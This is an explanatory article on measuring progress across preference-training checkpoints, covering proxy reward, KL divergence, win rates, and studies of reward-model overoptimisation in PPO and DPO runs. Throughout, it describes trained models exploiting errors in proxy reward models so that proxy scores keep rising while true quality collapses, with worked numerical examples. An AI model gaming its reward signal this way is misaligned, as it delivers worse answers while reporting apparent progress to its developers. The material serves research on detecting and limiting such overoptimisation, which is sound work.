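# Measuring alignment progress across preference-training checkpoints

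## What is measured at a checkpoint

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes by sampling one token at a time from these probabilities. Developers first train it on a vast body of text and then, usually, on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In preference training, they use judgements, made by people or another language model, about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. They hope the model will learn to write the sort of answers people prefer, which is alignment in a modest, practical sense.

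Training makes many small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. Developers periodically save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and then need to judge whether the checkpoint from step 900, for example, is better than the one from step 600. Asking many people to compare the two models' answers is too slow and expensive to repeat for every checkpoint, so developers rely on automatic measurements, chiefly reward, distance from the starting model, and win rate with or without a correction for length.

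### From judgements to a trained model

The older method begins with a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers fit it to the judgements so that preferred answers get higher numbers. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking by paired comparison. Under this model, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

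Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more probable. Unchecked, this would push the model towards text on which the reward model was never accurate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift. In the notation of this section, the objective that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from is to maximise

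> average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Here x is a prompt, π is the model in training, y is an answer that π writes, and ρ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model that training started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from ρ's.

The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises drift from ρ. The model that maximises this objective exactly would take each answer's probability under ρ, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. If answer A scores half a point higher than answer B, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of about 2.7 when β is 0.5, and about 148 when β is 0.1. A smaller β therefore allows the model to move further from its starting point to increase the reward.

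Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model by running that formula backwards. If the ideal model follows from the reward, the reward can also be recovered from the ideal model: it equals β · log[π(y)/ρ(y)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to minimise, on each pair:

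> −log σ( β · log[π(A)/ρ(A)] − β · log[π(B)/ρ(B)] )

with A the preferred answer and B the rejected one. Training raises the probability of A relative to B, and pushes hardest on pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. The model writes nothing during training. The whole procedure is supervised learning on a fixed file of pairs, which is much of its appeal.

### Reward

Developers measure a checkpoint's proxy reward by sampling an answer to each of a set of held-out prompts, which were not used in training, then scoring the answers with the reward model and averaging the scores. The reward is a proxy because the reward model stands in for the people whose judgements it learned from. Held-out prompts guard against a model that has memorised its training prompts, but not against mistakes in the reward model. In *Lecture 9* of a course on post-training, Lambert stresses that the proxy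 reward can keep rising on held-out data while actual user satisfaction does not.

The average reward also has no natural zero point. Bradley–Terry depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every answer does not change how well the reward model fits the judgements. An average of 2.4 is therefore informative only when compared with another checkpoint's average, from the same reward model on the same prompts.

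DPO trains no separate reward model, but it gives any answer y an implicit reward, β · log[π(y)/ρ(y)], where π is the model being trained and ρ is the reference model. Reward accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. Measuring it takes little compute, since both models only have to score existing text. However, a pair can count as correct even if the model has become less likely to write the preferred answer. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of the preferred answer by 20 and that of the rejected answer by 50. The implicit rewards are −2 and −5, so the pair counts as correct, although the model is now far less likely to write either answer.

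In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested how well reward accuracy tracks the quality of a model's output. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and compared reward accuracy with win rates judged by GPT-4. For DPO, they found little or no correlation. IPO, a related method that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models scored higher on both measures; the relationship disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss predicted win rate no better than reward accuracy did. The study covered only small models on one task, but its results are a good reason not to choose a DPO checkpoint by its training statistics.

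### Distance from the reference model

KL from the reference is the average of log[π(y)/ρ(y)] over answers y that the trained model writes, where π(y) and ρ(y) are the probabilities of the answer under the trained model and the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An exact value would require a sum over every possible string of text, so in practice people estimate it. In *Lecture 10* of the same course, Lambert describes how to do this by sampling answers from the checkpoint, computing the log-probability of each token under both models, adding up the differences along each answer, and averaging over answers.

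The simple estimate of KL is right on average but noisy. The true KL is never negative, but the log-ratio for a single answer can be, and so can the mean of a small sample. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured this noise in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, using a small GPT-2 model after DPO training towards positive film reviews. Over 512 prompts with one sampled answer each, the simple estimate was 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. Computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at every position, instead of using only the sampled token, reduced the standard deviation to 0.11.

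A popular alternative, K3, did much worse in the GPT-2 experiment, giving 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. With r now standing for the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's, the simple estimator (K1) is −log r and K3 is r − 1 − log r, which can never be negative. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, describe K3 as the lower-variance choice, which is why many people use it. The disagreement probably arises because Amini and colleagues applied the formula to the probability of the whole answer, where r occasionally becomes enormous, while Shah and colleagues apply it token by token. KL values can be compared across checkpoints only if the estimator stays the same.

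Changes in answer length can mislead more than noise does. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the KL of a whole answer (the sequence KL) is the expected sum of the KLs at its tokens. Suppose a checkpoint differs from the reference model by 0.05 nats per token, so that each token it writes is typically about 5% more probable than before. A 200-token answer then has a sequence KL of 10 nats. If later training doubles the answers to 400 tokens and leaves the per-token KL at 0.05, the sequence KL rises to 20. On a plot, the model appears to be moving rapidly away from the reference, although only the length of its answers has changed. Sequence KL and per-token KL are both legitimate measures, but a report that gives one without the other, or without the average length, is hard to interpret.

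The KL in the objective averages the log-ratio over answers that the trained model writes, so measuring it requires fresh samples from every checkpoint. With DPO, averaging over the preferred answers already in the dataset avoids the sampling but gives a different quantity. If the SFT stage trained the reference model on those same answers, as is common, this average is roughly minus the forward KL, KL(ρ ‖ π), which weights each answer by how likely the reference model was to write it.

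The divergence between the trained model and the reference model can depend heavily on which model's answers it is averaged over. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B 49.95% each and C 0.1%. After training, A and B have 25% each and C has 50%. The divergence is 0.69 nats averaged over the reference model's answers and 2.76 nats averaged over the trained model's. As C's probability under the reference model approaches zero, the second figure grows without limit, while the first barely changes. The DPO loss on a pair made up of A and B is the same as before training, because both probabilities fell by the same factor and the loss depends only on their ratio.

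Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that a model can fit its preference data well under DPO and still have an infinite KL from the reference on its own answers. With reinforcement learning against a reward model whose scores stay between −R and R, the model has a KL of at most 2R/β if it reaches the optimum of its objective. They then tested HyPO, a hybrid that keeps the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty computed on fresh answers. The task was again summarising Reddit posts, with a limit of 53 tokens per summary.

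| Model size (parameters) | Method | GPT-4 win rate | Reward-model score | KL on own answers (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 0.16 | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 0.37 | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 2.43 | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 2.51 | 49.0 |

A KL of 69 nats over at most 53 tokens is at least 1.3 nats per token, about 26 times the rate in the worked example above. DPO used a β throughout, but this did not prevent the divergence. At each size, the model with the lower KL also has the higher win rate, so KL alone does not measure quality. DPO's reward score rises from 0.16 to 2.43 between model sizes, while its win rate changes by two points. The reward models were built on the SFT models, so the two sizes presumably have different reward models, which would make their scores not comparable.

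The β set for a reinforcement learning run does not guarantee a given level of restraint either. Shah and colleagues compared four ways of applying the KL penalty, using K1 or K3 and placing it either in the reward or directly in the loss. Only K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient for the intended objective. The gradient of K1 in the loss averages to zero, so in expectation it provides no restraint at any β. Two runs with the same reported settings may therefore be restrained quite differently, and the measured KL is a better guide than β.

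According to Lambert, the first work to apply this kind of training to language models adjusted the KL penalty weight β automatically to hit a target KL. Developers later settled on a small fixed value, and many current recipes for reasoning and tool-using models, which take their reward from a checkable result, drop the penalty. The penalty is still standard in preference training, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes it as part of most implementations as of 2026. People still plot KL for runs without a penalty, partly because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

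### Win rate, and against whom

Unlike reward and KL, win rate relies on a judge from outside the training set-up. The checkpoint and a fixed opponent answer the same prompts, and the judge, another language model, decides which answer is better. The checkpoint's raw win rate is the share of prompts it wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known version, AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, as both opponent and judge. The judge gives a probability that the checkpoint's answer is better, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The two answers appear in random order to cancel any bias towards whichever comes first. A model compared with itself scores 50%.

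A win rate means very little unless the opponent is named. Suppose the SFT model wins 5% of the time against GPT-4, and suppose Bradley–Terry holds, so that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. A checkpoint that beats the SFT model 80% of the time should then beat GPT-4 about 17% of the time. At 90% against the SFT model, the figure against GPT-4 is 32%, and at 95% it is 50%. The step from 90% to 95% against the SFT model looks like levelling off, but it corresponds to an 18-point gain against GPT-4. Early in training or with weak models, a strong opponent can hide improvement instead, because even a real improvement changes a very low win rate only slightly. Alpaca 7B, an early open model, scores 2.6% on AlpacaEval.

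Real judges follow this arithmetic only roughly. Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO and PPO with human-written ones, and the win rates were about 61% and 57%. From these rates, Bradley–Terry predicts that DPO would beat PPO 54% of the time. GPT-4 did prefer DPO 54% of the time in a direct comparison when asked which summary was better and more concise, but the match is partly luck because DPO's sampling setting was slightly different. With a simpler judge prompt DPO won 47% of the time, and with human raters it won 58%. Win rates also depend on the test prompts. On news articles instead of Reddit posts, DPO's best win rate against human-written summaries was 36%. A curve across checkpoints therefore needs the same opponent, test prompts, judge, judge instructions and sampling settings at every point.

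The simplest measurement is mean answer length, the average number of tokens in the answers that the checkpoint has already written for the other tests. It belongs on the same plot as the win rate because judges tend to favour longer answers. When GPT-4 Turbo was asked for as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%. The length-controlled (LC) win rate uses a regression on the judge's decisions to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length.

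In many runs these measurements agree at first and later diverge. The proxy reward keeps rising, KL grows and answers get longer, while the win rate levels off or falls, in some DPO runs after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. The model may have learned as much as it can from its training signal and now be getting worse. Or it may still be learning, with the later gains hidden by an early jump in length, a biased judge or an opponent that has become too easy to beat. Much of the disagreement over how long to train is about which explanation is correct when a curve flattens.

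## The case that quality peaks: training against a reward model

When the proxy reward rises while the win rate stalls or falls, the simplest explanation is that the model is getting worse. This is hard to prove in a real training run because there is no easy way to measure true quality and compare it with the proxy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a large reward model in place of people. Their GPT-3 models are now outdated, but later work still uses the experiment's design.

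### An experiment with a known truth

Gao and colleagues took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the truth. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the preferred one. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 synthetic comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

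They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model against each proxy with PPO, using no KL penalty in the main runs. They used only the proxy's scores for training but also tracked the gold reward. They shifted both scales so that the starting model averaged zero on each.

Gold reward rose, peaked and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising throughout the measured range. After an early bend, proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL. KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, without levelling off. Neither the proxy curve nor the KL curve shows when gold reward peaks, so a developer who watches only those two will miss the peak.

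The gold model represents human preferences imperfectly, and the experiment cannot detect any harm that results. Its judgements are also perfectly consistent, whereas human annotators often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models, deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, and found the same rise and fall.

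### Where the peak falls

Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold reward in all their PPO runs. With d for the square root of the KL from the starting model, it is

> R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the curve. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty's weight, also written β, which this section calls w.

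To find the peak, set the slope to zero. The slope of R is α − β · log d − β, which vanishes when

> log d = α/β − 1

Substituting this back gives α − β · log d = β, so the peak height is β times the peak distance. Dividing the formula by that height removes both constants. The gain at u times the peak distance is u · (1 − log u) times the maximum gain.

This lets us calculate how much gold score is lost by stopping at the wrong time. Since KL grew with the square of the step count, d grew roughly in proportion to the step count, so u can also stand for training time. If the gold score peaks at step 1,000, then d at step 500 is about half its value at the peak.

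| Steps, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.33 | 1.77 | 95% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.72 | 7.39 | 0% |

Stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the possible gain, while running for twice the ideal number loses 39%. At about 2.7 times the ideal number, quality is back to its starting level. But the top of the curve is broad, so any checkpoint between steps 700 and 1,330 would be within 5% of the best. A noisy measure of quality could easily lead to the wrong choice within that range, but this would do little harm.

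The formula fails near the start of training because the predicted rate of improvement grows without limit as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope at zero, but this predicted the later part of the curve substantially worse, so they kept log d. The early rows of the table are therefore less reliable than the later ones, and the formula is of little use for the first few checkpoints of a run.

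The rest is open to some doubt because they chose the formula after looking at the curves. They did check that a fit to the low-KL part of each curve extrapolated to the high-KL part. Their evidence is stronger for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For that method, they chose a formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

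The position of the peak depends heavily on the reward model. Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. The formula for the peak has β in an exponent, so small changes in β move the peak a long way. If α/β is 3, the peak is at a KL of about 55 nats. If a better reward model then lowers β by a tenth, the peak moves to about 106 nats and is about 26% higher. A KL limit that worked for one reward model may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

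More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold reward, whereas using four times as many distinct comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data size. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap by studying how much KL a given amount of preference data can support.

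The size of the model being trained made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The comparison covers only two sizes, so it is weak evidence about much larger models.

### What a KL penalty does

Gao and colleagues tried several weights for a KL penalty, which seems the obvious remedy. When they plotted gold reward against KL, every run followed the same curve. A heavier penalty made the run settle at an earlier point on the curve, much like stopping training there.

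Suppose, as a rough approximation, that the proxy reward rises by c for each unit of d, the square root of the KL divergence. With a penalty weight of w, the objective is then about c·d − w·d², which is largest at d = c/(2w). Doubling the penalty weight therefore halves the distance at which the run settles. That distance doesn't depend on the gold reward, so the run may settle before quality peaks or after it.

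At the same KL, penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable improvement in gold reward. Comparing two runs by proxy reward at equal KL would therefore favour the penalised one without evidence that it was better. Gao and colleagues warn that these results may be sensitive to the training settings.

Coste and colleagues' results fit this account. With a single reward model and noisy labels, they needed a penalty weight of 0.2 to remove the decline, which reduced performance considerably. On the early-stopping view, that penalty stopped the run well before its peak. With an ensemble of five reward models, a weight of only 0.01 prevented the decline without notably reducing performance, whether they scored each answer by the lowest of the five scores or by the average minus an amount that grows with their disagreement. An ensemble can do this because it changes the reward itself,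 and so the shape of the curve.

However, ensembles do not reliably solve this problem. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) penalised disagreement among three reward models on a summarisation task. Their model's win rate against human-written summaries fell from 15.7% at the start of training to 6.1% at the end. Using larger reward models did not help. Three models may be too few, since Coste and colleagues saw a noticeable difference between ensembles of three and four.

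KL can be used to compare how much optimisation models have undergone only within one training method. Best-of-n has a KL of about log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and only 10 nats for n = 60,000. With PPO, both the improvement and the later decline took far more KL than with best-of-n. Each PPO update starts from the model that the last one produced, so drift accumulates, including drift that affects neither reward. For example, a model that switched from American to British spelling would increase its KL without making its answers better or worse.

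The best-of-n and PPO curves also have different shapes. For best-of-n, the fitted formula is R(d) = d · (α − β · d), with its own constants. Half the peak distance gives 75% of the peak gain and twice the distance gives none, while for PPO the same distances give 85% and 61%. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak. A claim such as "quality peaks at 100 nats" therefore means little without the training method and the reward model. The KL estimator also matters. Coste and colleagues used half the squared log-ratio, so their distances are not directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

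### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

An imperfect reward model does not automatically make a model worse. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

> Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold reward, where Var is the variance. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The proxy exaggerates the progress, but gold never falls. A decline needs errors of a different kind, which grow more important as training moves the model towards unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were nearly always better in the comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep giving extra credit for length well beyond the point where it helps anyone.

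Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A model can give only five answers, a to e, and the true reward of each is known. The trained model is the exact optimum of the penalised objective, so its probabilities are the starting probabilities reweighted by exp(proxy/w). Reducing w represents longer training. The last two columns give the probabilities under proxy A near the best point and at the end of the path, calculated from Wahi's inputs.

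| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B | Probability at w = 0.17 (proxy A) | Probability at w = 0.05 (proxy A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 1% | 0% |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 13% | 0% |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 55% | 20% |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 25% | 47% |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 6% | 33% |

Proxy A is nearly right about the three common answers and badly wrong about the two rare ones, d and e. At first, training moves probability from the worthless answer a to the excellent answer c, and the average true reward rises from 0.3085 to about 0.666. Once a has almost disappeared, the remaining way to raise the proxy is to move probability from c to d and e. The average true reward then falls to 0.398, while the proxy average rises from 0.79 to 0.92. This familiar rise and fall in true reward comes from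 errors that hardly mattered under the starting model, which rarely gave d or e.

Proxy B gives its highest score to answer a, which is the most common answer but worthless, so training makes a more common from the start. True reward falls immediately and ends near 0.09, while the average proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.89. True reward never peaks during training, so the best checkpoint is the model before training.

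In both cases, the average true reward rises along this path while the true and proxy rewards have a positive covariance over the current model's answers, and falls when that covariance turns negative. For proxy A, the covariance starts at about +0.10 and reaches zero when the true reward peaks. For proxy B, it starts at about −0.03, so the true reward falls from the start. The outcome therefore depends on how well the reward model ranks the current model's answers, which its accuracy on the original comparisons may not show.

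The eventual decline in quality is common because real reward models have systematic errors and training is good at finding them, but whether and when it happens depends on where those errors are. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), goes too far in calling the decline a "structural guarantee" when training optimises a simplified version of what people want. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly and does no harm.

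### Watching the reward model fail

Ono and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy during training. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using a proxy reward model of the same size and a gold reward model of 8 billion parameters. Every 50 steps, they sampled new summaries from the model and checked how often the proxy and gold models agreed about which of two summaries was better. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so a rate near that would mean the proxy no longer provides useful guidance. They also recorded KL.

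Agreement fell towards 50% as KL grew. Gold reward peaked at a KL of about 100 nats and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. The win rate against human-written summaries, as judged by the gold model, rose from 15.7% before training to a peak of 55.8%, then fell to 21.0% by step 2,000. One of the final summaries began "talks/ possible dates/ feelings for girl/ situation changed" and continued in the same way.

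A failing proxy does this damage through the training method, Dr.GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes eight answers, and the algorithm subtracts their average proxy score from each answer's score. The update then makes answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely, so a bad answer becomes more likely if the proxy scores it above the average. Ono and colleagues found that the share of answers on the wrong side of the average grew during training.

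Agreement averaged 52.9% over training, slightly better than chance, despite the collapse. This is probably because agreement counts every pair equally, while training gives more weight to answers with extreme proxy scores. A proxy can be right about slightly more than half of all pairs and still be wrong about the ones that influence training most.

These runs also raise a problem for the idea that a KL penalty amounts to early stopping. Ono and colleagues tried six settings, from no penalty to a weight of 0.2, and kept the one with the best gold win rate. If the penalty only set a stopping point, some weight should have held the model near 55.8%, yet the selected run ended at 21.0%. The six values may have been too widely spaced. A weak penalty may also only delay the decline in a run of this length, without stopping it.

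Larger models and better reward models fared better. The Pythia 2.8B proxy lost accuracy much more slowly than the 1B proxy. Training the 1B proxy on five times as much preference data raised the final win rate from 21% to 63%. Over 500 steps on the summarisation task, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters rose from 35.6% to 89.9%. On general instructions, however, the same kind of model fell from 47.9% to 42.3%. A short run can end with a high score even if quality peaks, because the run may stop before the decline erases the gains.

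Other recent experiments show the same pattern with different methods. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a peak followed by a sustained decline when training against a Bradley–Terry reward model with GRPO, the algorithm from which Dr.GRPO derives. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rubric scores as the reward. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 as the proxy score climbed to 72%. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier fitted Gao and colleagues' formula to DPO. The 2022 result was therefore not specific to GPT-3 or PPO, although the models in the more detailed of these studies are still small by current standards.

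### Retraining the reward model

If the reward model fails because the model has moved away from the answers it learned from, developers can collect judgements on the new answers and train it again. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, with a fresh reward model each time, and suppose that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. The total gain is then

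> d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

which is β · d · log k more than a single round would give. At the distance where a single round peaks, four rounds should bring about 2.4 times the gain.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated retraining directly in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter model. In each round, they collected new preferences from a 7-billion-parameter gold model, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Gold reward dropped below zero once KL passed about 200 nats in the first round, but stayed positive even at high KL in the fourth. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round, but the improvements diminished after the third, and some over-optimisation remained.

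The results depended heavily on which model each round started from. The best results came from restarting from the original SFT model every round and training the reward model on all the preferences collected so far. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model, the average gold reward in the third and fourth rounds never rose above zero, even with a better reward model. They attribute this to the model's answers having become too uniform. Averaging the weights with those of an earlier model generally helped, but did not fix the worst cases.

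Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes short rounds that each continue from the last, whereas Wolf and colleagues ran every round for thousands of steps, often well past its peak, so their result is not quite a test of the prediction. It does suggest that the prediction holds only if each round stops in time. A developer who plans to continue training from a checkpoint has more reason to stop early than one who will restart from the SFT model.

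In a single run, Ono and colleagues also retrained the reward model after every 100,000 sampled answers. The final win rate was 57.6%, compared with 21.0% for the ordinary runs. The ordinary runs had peaked at a similar 55.8%, but identifying their best checkpoint would have required the gold scores.

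## The case that quality peaks: direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that quality can peak and start to fall before a DPO run has finished its first pass through the data. This can happen even though DPO has no separate reward model whose mistakes a language model could exploit. In supervised learning of this kind, developers usually expect trouble only after several passes.

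### A peak within the first pass

In the Reddit summarisation runs described earlier, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters went through SFT and then trained for one epoch (a single pass) on 92,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers compared three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven values of β for each model size, 63 runs in all. They tested the final model and four evenly spaced earlier checkpoints from each run. Every checkpoint summarised the same 256 held-out posts, and GPT-4 Turbo compared its summaries with the ones in the dataset.

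An implicit-reward gap of 3 requires the log-ratios of the two answers to differ by 6 nats if β is 0.5, and by 30 nats if β is 0.1. A small β therefore allows a large KL divergence from the reference model during a run.

When Rafailov and colleagues compared runs with different KL budgets, win rate rose as the budget widened, then fell. They saw a similar pattern within single runs. Those with wide budgets did best after about 25% of the epoch, then got worse while KL kept growing. At their batch size of 128, an epoch is about 720 steps, so the best checkpoint came around step 180, only 30 steps after the learning rate finished warming up.

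The paper is inconsistent about which runs peak early. In the main text, they are the runs with "wider KL budgets". The caption to the plots for the largest models refers to "a lower KL constraint", which could mean the same thing, since a weaker constraint is a wider budget. But according to the caption for the two smaller models, the decline is worst under "a low KL budget", which is the opposite. The main text is probably right, and the second caption probably should have referred to a low β.

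The optimiser's behaviour also supports the main text. The runs used RMSProp, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so β should have little effect on a run's initial speed. It matters later, when the updates shrink at a high β but continue at a low one. Runs with narrow budgets would then slow down near the peak or before it, while those with wide budgets would continue past it.

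Checkpoints this far apart locate the peak only to within a fifth or a quarter of an epoch. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small drop between two checkpoints is weak evidence that quality fell. The pattern across many runs is better evidence than any one curve, although the runs use the same test prompts and so share some of the error.

Gao and colleagues' formula for the gold reward also fitted these win rates, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well as the formula, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't favour the formula over this quadratic. Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends for DPO and SLiC with a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, trained on a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding a length penalty to the loss did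 not remove the decline either.

This evidence is weaker than Gao and colleagues' in one respect. They defined their gold reward as the true measure of quality, whereas GPT-4 is another imperfect judge of summaries.

### Why the loss function and model size matter

The three losses differ in how far they push the gap, z, between the implicit rewards. DPO's loss is −log σ(z), which keeps falling however large z becomes. SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once z reaches 1. IPO uses (z − 1)², which is also zero at 1 but rises again beyond it, so training shrinks any gap larger than 1.

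The difference is clearest when judges disagree. Suppose a dataset contains many nearly identical pairs, and judges prefer answer A in a share p of them. The average loss is then lowest when the gap is log[p/(1 − p)] for DPO, 1 for SLiC and 2p − 1 for IPO.

| Share of judgements preferring A | Best gap, DPO | Best gap, SLiC | Best gap, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1 | 0.4 |
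| 95% | 2.94 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100% | no limit | 1 or more | 1 |

Dividing by β gives the change in log-ratio that minimises each loss. At 70% agreement and a β of 0.1, this is 8.5 nats for DPO, 10 for SLiC and 4 for IPO. The bottom row matters in practice because most datasets contain a single judgement for each pair, so every pair looks unanimous. DPO's loss then keeps falling however far the model separates the two answers.

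The experiments fit this account. DPO and SLiC performed alike, while IPO reached lower KL at the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no decline in quality. But IPO may have over-optimised less only because its runs ended at a lower KL, before quality began to fall, and a smaller β might have taken them past that point.

Model size had a large effect with every loss function. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter models drifted much further than the larger ones, had lower win rates and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were the least prone to decline.

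Gao and colleagues found that a larger reward model delayed the peak, but the size of the model being trained barely moved it. A DPO model is both the model being trained and the reward model, because its own probabilities define the implicit reward. A larger DPO model is therefore also a larger reward model, which probably explains why size helps here.

### Why the training statistics miss the peak

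Neither training loss nor reward accuracy was a useful guide to win rate in these experiments. Rafailov and colleagues contrast this with pretraining and instruction tuning, where a lower loss usually goes with a better model. The mismatch probably arises because both statistics are computed on answers already in the dataset, while the win rate depends on what the model writes. A model can therefore keep getting better at ranking the dataset's summaries while its own get worse.

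The log-probability of the preferred answers is more confusing because it often falls during DPO, even though training is supposed to favour those answers. Some fall is unavoidable if the SFT stage used the same answers, as it usually does, so a fall doesn't by itself mean that training has failed.

Suppose half the preferred answers to a prompt are good and half are mediocre, and each was chosen over a worse answer. After SFT, the model writes each kind half the time. Preference training then raises the share of good answers to 80% and cuts the share of mediocre ones to 20%. The log-probability of the good answers rises by 0.47, and that of the mediocre ones falls by 0.92. The average log-probability of the preferred answers in the dataset therefore falls by 0.22, even though the model now writes good answers more often.

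Any change in the probabilities causes the same fall, because the average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL, which is never negative. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this fall, measured on held-out preferred answers. They again found a hump, with win rate rising as the preferred answers became less likely, then dropping as they became less likely still.

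The argument does not cover preferred answers from other models, which are now common. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer a larger model's answers to a smaller one's. They tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Only two pairings made the model worse than before training. In both, the preferred answers came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from one of the next two largest, with 32 or 14 billion. The log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell during these runs. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall is especially harmful when both answers are much better than anything the model can write, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. A falling log-probability is therefore ambiguous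 without knowing where the preferred answers came from.

### Where the probability goes

If the preferred and rejected answers both become less likely, other answers must become more likely. Rafailov and colleagues think this causes the decline. As in the earlier example with answers A, B and C, the loss does not prevent probability from moving to answers that are not in the data.

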